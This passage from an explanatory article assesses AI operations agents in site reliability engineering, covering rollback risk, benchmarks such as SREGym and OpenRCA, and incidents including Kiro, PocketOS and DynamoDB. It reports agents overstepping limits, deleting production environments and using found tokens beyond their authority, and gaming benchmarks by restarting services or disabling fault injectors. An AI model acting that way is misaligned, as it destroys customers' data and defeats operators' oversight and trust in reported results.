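The fourth route therefore seems best for emergencies, but the agent has to pause the controller for that one setting, make the change, propose the same change to the repository, and keep the incident open until somebody merges it and the controller is running again. If nobody restarts the controller, later fixes made in the repository won't reach production. AWS's directed actions change the running system, so a customer who keeps settings in a repository also has to update them there. The agent can write specifications for a coding agent to implement, which may make that update quicker.

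Some values shouldn't be in the repository. If the file specifies five copies of the payment service and an autoscaler has raised the number to nine, a release that enforces the file will remove four copies while traffic is high. Teams avoid this by recording only a minimum and a maximum and letting the autoscaler set the current number. Customer data is also kept outside the repository, so restoring last week's files doesn't change account balances.

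### When a rollback removes too much

Rollback becomes harder as agents write more code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. By the time someone discovers a faulty change, other changes have followed it, so returning to the last good version removes those as well.

The shop's leak took twelve hours to cause an alarm. If the payment service gets six changes a day, about three have followed the faulty one by then. If agents raise the rate to 24 a day, there are twelve. Let one change in ten be a bug fix or security patch that the shop can't safely lose. The chance that a rollback removes at least one is

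$$1 - 0.9^{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of later changes. It is 27% for three changes and 72% for twelve. An agent that rolls back to restore payments could quite easily reopen a security hole that the team closed that evening.

Google proposes two remedies. The first is to put more new code behind feature flags, so that an agent can switch off the faulty path in seconds without affecting the other changes. The second is fix-forward with AI, in which an agent writes and deploys a small patch for the fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that reliability engineers must adopt both, but they report no success rate for the patches.

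Flags also have drawbacks. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody tests them all. If the values are stored outside the repository, an emergency switch is also a new source of drift. A fix-forward adds another change to a system that a change has just broken, and the agent writes it under time pressure. Rollback returns to code that has already run in production, and it remains the better choice when few changes have followed the faulty one and the stored data still works with the old version. An engineer can also remove only the faulty change. The resulting combination has never run, so it needs a build and tests like any other release, and it may not work if later changes depend on the one removed.

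Finding the fault earlier would reduce $n$ directly. Google wants automated checks that judge a release's health much faster than a traditional canary, but slow faults limit how short a check can be. If each canary lasts twelve hours and the team runs one at a time, it can make two releases a day, and each must contain twelve of the day's 24 changes. When a release fails, the team has to work out which of the twelve caused the failure. A shorter canary would let the team put fewer changes in each release, but it may miss the leak.

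### Faster delivery and less stable software

The annual surveys by DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme at Google, give some idea of how AI affects this balance across the industry. DORA measures throughput, roughly how quickly changes reach users, and instability, which covers failed deployments and unplanned deployments to repair them. In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. In the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, 90% of them using AI at work, adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability.

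These associations come from people's reports about their own organisations, so they don't prove that AI caused the instability. They also concern AI in software work generally, much of it help with writing code, and provide little evidence about operations agents. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies start writing changes faster before they improve the testing and recovery around them.

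Amazon's results on speed are similar. Martin Beeby of AWS said at re:Invent that, in a study of how often code changes reached customers, teams that changed their working habits around agents slowed down at first and later reached a median fourfold improvement. He gave no further details, so it is unclear how many of the extra changes failed.

That number matters because a team's error budget doesn't grow with the number of releases. If a team makes 100 changes a month and 5% cause an outage, a 43-minute budget allows each of the five outages to last almost nine minutes. At 400 changes and the same failure rate, each of the twenty outages can last only about two minutes. Agents would have to cut the failure rate or the repair time by the same factor as they raise the volume of changes. Otherwise the team would use up its budget and have to stop releasing, which is the conflict between developers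 and operators that error budgets were meant to settle.

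## How well do operations agents perform?

Operations agents read telemetry quickly and well but are less reliable at explaining failures, and hardly any published evidence shows that their changes improve production systems. In recent tests, the two strongest agents restored a deliberately broken service in about three quarters of attempts, sometimes without identifying the fault. There is less evidence from real incidents. A controlled experiment at Google found that an agent's advice cut the average time to restore service by 10%. Most reports of larger improvements come from vendors and don't state what the agent was compared with.

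### Twenty-two systems and five grades of evidence

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and two, Nissist and STRATUS, could change the running system. None was designed to seek approval before acting. The audit covers published research and leaves out Google's AI Operator and commercial products, so it understates how much authority companies already give their agents.

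The audit also grades the evidence for each system.

| Grade | What the researchers did | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Proposed a design | That the design is feasible |
| E1 | Tested on public or constructed data, including injected faults | How the system compares with others, but not how it copes with natural failures |
| E2 | Replayed past production incidents | Accuracy on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
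| E3 | Ran a user study or put a component into use | That people use it, but not that the service improved |
| E4 | Compared outcomes in production, counting recovery and harm | Whether the service did better |

Twelve of the 22 systems reach E3, mostly for advice or investigation. A grade applies only to the part that researchers tested. For example, RCACopilot's component for collecting diagnostic data runs in production, but that isn't evidence that the language model interprets the data correctly. Researchers tested FLASH, one of the read-only investigators, on 250 real incidents but replaced the live tools with prepared answers, so they couldn't test how the agent handles a slow or failing tool.

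Neither of the systems that can change production has E4 evidence. Nissist has a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and STRATUS has only benchmark results. In general, systems with more authority have weaker evidence, partly because a wrong action in a production trial affects customers, while a wrong diagnosis wastes an engineer's time.

### Narya's fifteen months in production

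Zhao and colleagues found only one E4 result, for Narya, an older system that isn't a language-model agent. Narya predicts failures that would interrupt virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent from a cloud provider, and takes preventive actions from a small fixed set. The evidence covers fifteen months in production and nine experiments.

Measuring prevention particularly requires a controlled comparison, because nobody can see a failure that didn't happen. Suppose a system flags 1,000 machines, acts on all of them, and 60 fail anyway. Its makers could claim to have saved 940. But if 100 fail in a similar group of 1,000 that the system leaves alone, it has saved only 40, because the other 900 would have kept running without its help.

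Zhao and colleagues don't give the size of Narya's effect. They say the evidence is strong because the range of actions is narrow and the conditions for safety are clear. A team can automatically measure whether a machine stayed up, thousands of times, and compare one action with another. An agent that can do anything an engineer might do produces a different sort of incident each time, which leaves little to compare. Zhao and colleagues advise companies to start with an action that is frequent, reversible and automatically testable. Restarting a stuck program would qualify more easily than rolling back a payment service.

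### How a benchmark breaks a system and marks the repair

Without production results, researchers rely on benchmarks. Some consist of recorded telemetry, which an agent can search but not change. Others run a live application, break it and let the agent try to repair it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a live benchmark with 90 problems.

SREGym sets up a problem by installing an application, such as a hotel booking site, on Kubernetes and sending it simulated customer requests. It then injects a fault. For example, it may give the service that handles user accounts the wrong network port, which makes requests fail. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces, and run Kubernetes commands that inspect or change the system. It submits a written diagnosis, then attempts a repair without being told whether the diagnosis was right. It submits again when it decides the repair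 is finished.

A language model marks the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions in three groups. They cover whether the agent found the component where the fault began, whether it described the fault in detail, and whether it judged correctly how far the damage reached. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the shares of "yes" answers in the groups, the diagnosis passes when

$$\frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3}{3} \ge \frac{7}{9}.$$

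An agent that gets a whole group wrong can score at most 6/9, so it fails. Naming the right service is therefore not enough.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the diagnoses and also powered two of the agents in the test. It could have favoured those agents, but a human expert who independently marked 100 diagnoses agreed with it on 95.

SREGym grades a repair by checking whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again, using customers' success rates as well as the state of the servers. This is stricter than checking whether the alarm has cleared, since restarting the shop's payment service would be enough to clear it.

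### Diagnosing a failure and restoring the service

Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model. They ran STRATUS, which researchers built for operations, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. They also tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Each combination tried every problem three times.

The published rates let us calculate how often diagnosis and repair coincided. The table covers the runs without background disturbances and gives percentages of all attempts.

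| Agent and model | Diagnosed and restored | Diagnosed only | Restored only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7 | 11.9 | 14.9 | 12.5 |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8 | 6.7 | 23.7 | 14.8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53.3 | 16.7 | 10.4 | 19.6 |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 27.4 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 46.6 |

Codex found the cause in 70% of attempts but restored the service in only 64%. STRATUS with Sonnet restored the service more often (78.5%) than it diagnosed the problem correctly (61.5%), and about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. STRATUS, which can undo a failed repair and try again, shares several authors with SREGym, though SREGym's results put Claude Code ahead overall.

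An agent that misdiagnoses a failure can still repair it, either by recognising a symptom and applying a remedy that happens to work, or by noticing that the failure persists and revising its explanation. STRATUS with Sonnet made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Repeated attempts are useful, but in production each failed attempt is another change to a system that customers are using.

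GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models would probably score higher, but the gaps between kinds of problem may persist. On 34 problems that Clark and colleagues took from two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, Claude Code diagnosed the fault and restored the service in 61% of attempts. It did so in 28% of attempts on 13 problems with kinds of failure found only in SREGym. The success rates on the two sets were 64% and 18% for STRATUS with Sonnet, and 58% and 15% for Codex.

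One of the new problems made a disk return occasional read errors. STRATUS and Claude Code attributed the problem to the application's error handling in every run, and neither suggested checking the disk. An engineer who followed their advice would have looked for a bug in working code while the disk kept returning errors.

Another problem resembles the retries that made the shop's failure worse. Clark and colleagues gave a hotel booking site a time limit of 50 milliseconds per call and up to 30 retries, sent it 3,000 requests a second, and briefly overloaded its processors. If every attempt timed out, retries could raise the traffic to 3,000 × 31 = 93,000 attempts a second. The retries alone then keep the site busy, so it stays down after the overload ends, which engineers call a metastable failure. The agents reliably spotted the badly chosen retry settings, but no agent in any of these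 problems identified both the settings and the shortage of processing power that interacted with them.

Clark and colleagues also repeated every test with small unrelated disturbances, such as a restarting program or a few delayed messages. Two of these occurred every five minutes and lasted two minutes each. Diagnosis got worse for every combination, by about ten percentage points for both Claude Code and Codex. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but discarded it because it didn't fit the disturbance it was pursuing. Repair rates hardly changed, except that the rate for STRATUS with Sonnet dropped from 78.5% to 61.1%.

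These differences are rough, because 13 problems tried three times each give only 39 attempts. On those problems, Claude Code scored 49% with the disturbances and 28% without them. Extra noise is unlikely to help an agent diagnose a metastable failure, so chance probably explains much of the gap.

### Naming the right service for the wrong reason

Benchmarks built on recorded telemetry can examine the explanation more closely. In the first OpenRCA benchmark, published in 2025, agents searched more than 68 gigabytes of data on 335 failures, and the best solved 11.34%. That figure is now history. OpenRCA 2.0 has 500 cases in which every step from cause to symptom has a label. The results that Zhao and colleagues quote from it fall steeply as the standard rises:

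| What the agent had to get right | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The faulty service | 76.0% |
| A verified path from cause to symptom | 61.5% |
| The complete set of root causes | 20.7% |

The rise from 11% to 76% doesn't measure progress, because the two versions have different cases and scoring. Zhao and colleagues also don't name the models behind these results, so it would be unwise to rank them against SREGym's. Comparing results within the table is more useful. In many cases, an agent named the right service but could not show how the fault reached customers, or found one cause and missed another.

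In the shop, an agent that blamed the payment service because "its database is slow" would get credit for naming the service, and might even restart it and clear the alarm. An agent that found the leaking cache would do better, but it might still miss that checkout turned slow payments into an overload by resending failed calls. If the engineers fix only the cache, the same retries will make the next fault worse.

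ORCA-bench tests whether coding agents are ready for on-call diagnosis. It has 1,079 tasks on a live system, and agents can read the source code as well as the telemetry. Zhao and colleagues report that access to the code changed the results on every measure, and that agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases. Because 40% is a maximum, it doesn't show how often a typical agent does this. A company that lets an agent act on its own diagnosis would still need to know how often that agent invents a cause when the evidence is poor.

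Benchmarks that treat diagnosis as multiple choice also give agents no credit for admitting they don't know the cause. Most current benchmarks score "I can't tell" as a failure, the same as a confident wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues want benchmarks to include cases where the decisive evidence is missing or the true cause isn't among the candidates, and to reward agents that escalate. They also want agents to lose more points for attempting an unsupported change than for making an unnecessary query.

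### How a benchmark score can mislead

Some benchmarks give credit for repairs that leave the defect in place. ITBench sets live tasks in reliability, cost management and compliance, and Zhao and colleagues describe the reported success rates as low. But Clark and colleagues report that a loop that repeatedly restarts programs can pass 8 of its 18 mitigation problems, because restarting clears the alert without fixing the defect. An agent could therefore score well on those 8 problems without understanding what went wrong.

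An agent can also exploit the way a benchmark creates a failure. In ITBench and AIOpsLab, the agent can find the program that injects the fault and switch it off, but production has no such program. SREGym hides its fault injectors from the agent and, where possible, changes the system itself so that there is a real defect to repair.

The number of attempts matters as well. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, report that their agent solved 66.3% of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks, against 41.9% for the best earlier system. Their figure counts a task as solved if any of five runs succeeds. An agent that succeeds by luck in one run out of five would pass this test with probability

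$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

Single-attempt scores matter because in a real incident nobody can run the agent five times from the same starting point and keep the best result. In one attempt at each of 63 tasks, a small open model that Yang and colleagues trained for the work solved 42.9%, up from 33.7% before training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 41.3%, or about one task fewer. Companies that can't send their telemetry to an outside provider can run a small model like this on their own machines.

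Failures in even a well-built benchmark are cleaner than those in production. Researchers usually inject one fault at a known moment into a system they understand, while real faults may develop over weeks, overlap or start with an outside supplier. Benchmarks based on past incidents are more realistic, but they over-represent failures that somebody noticed and wrote up. An agent may also have been trained on a public benchmark and recognise its conventions.

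### Results from real incidents

The best field evidence comes from Google's incident hypotheses, which advise engineers responding to incidents. When engineers declare an incident, the system compares current anomalies, logs and playbooks with similar past incidents, then gives responders one likely cause and steps for checking it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a 10% reduction in mean time to mitigate in an A/B test that provided hypotheses for some incidents and not others. This kind of test can separate the effect of the advice from other changes, such as better monitoring or a month with easier incidents.

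They don't give the number of incidents, the uncertainty of the estimate, or whether they measured time from the failure or from its detection. They also don't report whether wrong hypotheses caused any harm, so the result falls short of the survey's top grade. The result also doesn't show what an agent would achieve alone, since engineers made the decisions.

Google's investigation dashboards gather the relevant evidence for each incident on one screen, and more than a hundred specialised programs check for known symptoms in parallel. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit the dashboards with a larger improvement, a reduction of roughly 44% in mean time to mitigation "for supported incidents", but do not say what they compared those incidents with. If they compared them with unsupported incidents, the supported ones may simply have been easier. If they compared them with earlier incidents,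 other improvements at Google may explain part of the drop. The starting point for measuring time to mitigation is missing here too.

They also report that automatic anomaly detection increased findings by 195%. More findings help only if they are relevant, and agents tested on SREGym were less accurate when there were more anomalies to find.

Google checks its agents every night on recent incidents, but it is hard to establish the right answer for each one. Software labels some incidents automatically, experts verify a sample, and Google uses that sample to correct for errors in the rest. Engineers supply many of the verified labels by accepting, changing or rejecting a suggested record of how they fixed an incident. This saves work, but an engineer who accepts a wrong suggestion in a hurry adds an error to the data used to test future agents.

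Vendors' own figures are weaker evidence. AWS says that DevOps Agent reduces the time to resolve incidents by "up to 75%". That is the best case, and a typical customer may save very little time. ResolveAI reports that its specialised model, SRE-1, raised the success rate from 6.9% to 38.8% on a set of hard cases the company chose itself. That choice can exaggerate the gain. If the company picked cases because an earlier model had failed on them, a different model of the same overall quality would probably score higher, since it would fail on different ones.

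Engineers' accounts add detail that averages leave out, though they don't measure how often an agent succeeds. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk, Palcuie describes using Anthropic's Claude models in incidents that affect Claude. He answers the title question with "no", although he works on reliability at Anthropic and so has a reason to praise the product.

Palcuie calls language models "superhuman" at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, he asked Claude Code to investigate why Claude was returning server errors. Within seconds it found a fault in the image-processing code. It then found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images, that about 200 accounts were sending them, and that someone had created roughly 4,000 similar accounts in the same period. It concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug and wouldn't have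 called the account abuse team.

The same tool repeatedly misread another kind of incident. Claude's servers keep a cache of intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. When they lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts, and requests roughly double just as errors appear. When shown the graph, Claude would attribute the increase to higher demand and recommend more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note fixed this mistake, but he expects the model to confuse correlation with cause in many other situations, and he expects an inexperienced colleague to believe it.

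His account fits the SREGym results well. In both, agents collect evidence quickly and then settle on the first explanation that matches a visible pattern. Adding servers is also an easy mistake to make, because the extra capacity may relieve the symptoms and appear to confirm the mistaken diagnosis.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude diagnosing a fault in the pipelines that test and release code. A colleague reported at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running, and Claude traced the problem to a feature flag that someone had switched on that morning. This is one favourable case from the company that sells the product, and a failure in a test pipeline doesn't directly affect users. The case still suggests a good use for these agents, since the evidence was in the records and an engineer would have spent an hour finding it.

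### What an average hides

A fall in mean time to mitigate is compatible with serious harm in some incidents. Suppose incidents at a company last an hour on average. An agent's advice saves 20 minutes in four incidents out of five, and in the fifth a wrong lead costs the engineers 50 minutes. The average change is

$$0.8 \times (-20) + 0.2 \times 50 = -6 \text{ minutes,}$$

a reduction of 10%, the same as in Google's test. Nothing suggests that Google's hypotheses have this pattern, but the average alone can't rule it out.

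Rare disasters barely affect the average time an agent saves. If an agent saves six minutes in most incidents but once in 500 turns a one-hour outage into a ten-hour one, the average saving falls from 6 minutes to 4.9. A trial of 250 incidents has a $0.998^{250}$, or about 61%, chance of including no such disaster. The average also gives the same weight to an outage that affects one customer as to one that affects everybody, so a company should record how many users each incident affected and look at the worst cases separately.

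The reported reduction in incident length can depend as much on which incidents are counted as on the agent. If 80 of 100 incidents are easy and last 20 minutes each, and the other 20 are hard and last 200 minutes each, the mean is 56 minutes. If an agent handles only the easy incidents and halves their length, its vendor can report a 50% reduction "for supported incidents". Over all 100, the mean falls to 48 minutes, a reduction of 14%, because the hard incidents, which cause most of the downtime, last as long as before.

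Measuring only some incidents can also make a good agent look bad. If the agent resolves every easy incident alone and the company measures only the ones that reach an engineer, the engineers' mean time rises from 56 minutes to 200. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for the number of incidents an agent could have attempted, the number it did attempt, and how often it gave up or needed a person. Averages also need a fixed rule for failed attempts. SREGym counts a run that reaches the 30-minute limit as 30 minutes, so an agent can't improve its average by failing on the slow problems.

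Suppressed symptoms distort mean time to mitigate most directly, because each return of the fault counts as a new incident. Suppose an agent restarts the shop's payment service whenever the cache fills its memory, which happens every twelve hours and causes a five-minute outage. Over a week, the shop has 14 incidents and 70 minutes of downtime, more than the 43 minutes that a 99.9% target allows for a month. An engineer who took 30 minutes to find the faulty release and roll it back would have had one incident and 30 minutes of downtime. The agent's mean time to mitigate is one-sixth of the engineer's, although the shop has more than twice as much downtime with the agent.

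## What has gone wrong, and why?

In the best-documented failures, an agent deleted something customers were using, which somebody's credentials allowed it to do. The agent usually had an ordinary task and either took a destructive shortcut or mistook production for a test copy. Most were coding agents with access to production, not dedicated operations agents. In an older kind of operations failure, several automatic controllers each work as designed but together bring down a service. A long AWS outage in October 2025 happened this way, with no language model involved.

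*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, separates actual harm from harm that researchers only showed to be possible. It also treats each failure as a failure of the whole system, because a model does damage only with the credentials, tools and authority that people gave it. This view is useful when a company and its critics disagree about whether the AI is to blame.

### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

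In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, change a system that customers use. Kiro's plan was to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported this, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

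Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on). By Amazon's account, the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one region, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the event brief but gives no duration. If it did last 13 hours, a service with a 99.9% target would have used up eighteen months of error budget. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks before acting by default. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's public statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted an environment. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool. Amazon says the claim that this outage affected AWS is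 entirely false.

If Amazon is right, an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand, and the remedy is to correct the role and require peer review for production access, which Amazon has done. If the Financial Times is right, a company also has to ask why the tool chose deletion, and may need to block agents from running some commands that it trusts its engineers to run.

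The two accounts are largely compatible. The role determines how much a mistake can destroy, and the tool's behaviour affects how often mistakes happen. Suppose engineers with that role wrongly delete an environment once in 100,000 tasks. An agent with the same faulty role and the same error rate would wrongly delete ten times as many environments if it did ten times as many tasks. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it hasn't published any rates.

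The most useful missing fact is whether the engineer approved the deletion. If Kiro requested approval and the engineer gave it, the review failed. If the engineer had turned off approval requests, Kiro was acting with an engineer's full permissions and nobody was checking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody checked.

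### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, describes the events in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment when it found credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also gave permission to delete volumes. With a single request, the agent took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production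 database.

The rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. When he wrote his post, about 30 hours after the deletion, he believed the recent backups had been deleted with the volume, and Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

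The claim that PocketOS lost three months of data comes from that post and is out of date. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is running again "with all their data". Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane and Railway both say the recovery took 30 minutes, counted from when Crane and Railway's chief executive made contact. Counted from the deletion, it took about two days. Somebody would also have had to combine the recovered data with whatever the firms had entered over the weekend.

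Crane and Railway still disagree about the tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already create tokens limited to one project and environment, but conceded that Railway didn't make the difference obvious. He also explained that the deletion took effect at once because the agent used an older programming interface, which lacked the 48-hour delay that let customers reverse a volume deletion made through Railway's website. Railway has since added a delay to the older interface.

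Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion and published its "confession", in which it said it had guessed that only staging would be affected. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a disaster produces a plausible explanation from the conversation so far. It might have written an equally apologetic one if the cause had been different. The record of the commands it ran is more reliable.

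### Bad advice at Amazon's online shop

Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that somebody removed the phrase before staff met to discuss the incidents.

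In a published correction, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't say which incident this was, so nobody can attribute the six-hour failure to AI on this evidence. CNBC reported that a senior vice president afterwards planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

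Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. But by its own account, the error began with an agent's bad advice. The agent had only the lowest of the five degrees of authority, giving advice, and a person made the change. Companies often start with advice because it seems safe. It is safer than letting an agent act, but its safety still depends on an engineer having the time and knowledge to notice when the advice is wrong.

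### How far do these cases apply to operations agents?

Kiro and Cursor are coding tools, and some operations agents have protections that these tools lacked. Google's AI Operator, for example, can only request actions from a fixed register, so it could not have composed the deletion request in the PocketOS case. The cases also don't give a failure rate that could be applied to operations agents, because nobody has published how many tasks the tools completed without harm.

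Other features do carry over. PocketOS's agent reached production by accident, but an operations agent needs access to production to do its job. It also works when readings are abnormal and people want a quick result. Deleting something and recreating it is a normal repair in operations. Kubernetes routinely replaces failed copies of a program this way, which is safe because those copies usually hold no data of their own. Doing the same to a database destroys its data, so an agent that has learned to replace whatever is broken must know which things it can safely replace.

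Larger collections of failures also suggest that ordinary work is the main danger. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed coding-agent failures that users had reported on GitHub. The most serious ones arose from normal tasks, not attacks. Users are more likely to report serious failures than trivial ones, so the collection is better evidence of what kinds of failure occur than of how common each kind is.

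*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions. In 10.2% of the episodes where an agent and its user were at odds, the agent had done more than the user asked, for instance by treating a question as permission to change code. Errors in operating the environment, such as wrong paths or checks run against the wrong target, made up only 2.9%, and the agents corrected about a fifth of these themselves, because the tools often returned an error at once. An agent that deletes the wrong database gets no such error, because the command works and the tool reports success.

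### How an ordinary task ends in a deletion

An agent on an engineer's machine can read most of what the engineer can read, including files with forgotten tokens. PocketOS's agent in principle had no permission to delete a production volume, but it could use the permissions attached to any token it found. An engineer who lacks the right password would normally ask a colleague for it, while an agent may use a token from an unrelated file to finish the task. Limiting the agent's own account therefore achieves little if the agent can use somebody else's.

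Agents also mistake one environment for another. A storage volume's identifier doesn't show whether customers depend on its contents. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website with years of course data while using Claude Code to update a new site from a new laptop. Because of a small setup mistake, the automation couldn't tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to remove, and it erased the real one. AWS's support staff helped him restore the data. Grigorev wrote afterwards that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes. A later report, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, describes the loss of 48,000 files through a similar mistake, but it relies on one Reddit post that the poster has since deleted.

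The goal can favour deletion. If the task is to remove a mismatch, creating a fresh environment achieves that, and the task doesn't include keeping the data. A person would know to keep the data without being told. Writing this down as a rule helps, but it doesn't block anything. A rule in a prompt is one more piece of text that influences what the model does next, and the host's computers will carry out the agent's request whether or not it has followed the rule. PocketOS had project rules against destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although its user had declared a freeze on all changes.

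A wrong diagnosis can cause harm without any of these conditions. Suppose the agent in the online shop wrongly attributes the slow payments to the database and restarts it. The agent uses its own credentials, in the right environment, to take an action that its owners have approved. The restart interrupts every payment in progress, and the payment service keeps leaking memory. Tighter permissions would not prevent this kind of failure, although they would have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

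### Failures that look like success

Some failures go unnoticed because the system's automatic checks still pass. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs with language models. In eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something had failed while every check passed, lasting between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the system's output found about 70% of them, often because a digest looked thin or didn't arrive.

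Wu built and runs the system, classified the incidents with Claude's help, and included only failures that the checks had missed. The study therefore can't show how common silent failures are, but it explains in detail how they arise.

In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake put the error messages where the next model's input should have contained news items. That model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and sent it to the user. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". A conventional program given the same input might have crashed or printed the error, and either would have alerted somebody.

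In other incidents, software reported that things were working without evidence, though it invented nothing. During a nine-hour outage, a script restarted a component and reported success without checking that the component worked. In the 60-day case, the operating system was blocking the system's backups. It also blocked the tools that Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. An operations agent could easily make the same mistake in the shop. If it isn't allowed to read the payment service's memory figures and gets an empty answer, it may conclude that memory is fine. To prevent this, the tool has to return "access denied" as a separate result from an empty answer.

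The monitoring can also fail silently. For months, 67 of the system's checks ran no code, so they always passed. Wu found them only after deliberately breaking a rule and seeing its check still pass. Operations teams have long tested alarms this way, and it matters more when agents rely on the checks.

### A race between two programs

On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon's Northern Virginia region lost the DNS entry for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. DNS is the internet's address directory, so programs could no longer find the database, though it still existed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to a race, an error that occurs only when two processes finish in an unlucky order.

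A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the servers that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put these plans into effect. They work independently so that the failure of one doesn't stop the others. Before an Enactor begins, it checks that its plan is newer than the current one. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. The sequence was as follows (the plan numbers are invented).

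| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | | 99 |
| Waits, because its updates keep failing | Applies plan 150 | 150 |
| Applies plan 100 | Starts to clean up old plans | 100 |
| | Deletes plan 100 because it is far out of date | None |

The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor applied the plan. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They found the fault within 50 minutes and restored the address after a little over two and a half hours.

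Any agent can be caught by the gap between checking and acting, and a language model tends to widen the gap because it works slowly. The triage agent at Kiro takes a median of 13.6 minutes to investigate an alarm. If a service receives 24 changes a day at random times, the chance that at least one arrives during such an investigation is

$$1 - e^{-24 \times 13.6 / 1440} \approx 0.20.$$

One time in five, the system would therefore have changed between the start of the agent's investigation and its conclusion. The agent should repeat the check that its decision depends on as part of making the change, for example by requesting a rollback only if the faulty version is still running.

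Restoring the database's address did not end the outage. AWS manages its physical servers with a system that holds a lease on each one and must keep renewing it. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable, and the system tried to re-establish them all at once. Each attempt took so long that it timed out and went back into the queue, so the system made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines to empty their queues. The leases were restored about three hours after the database.

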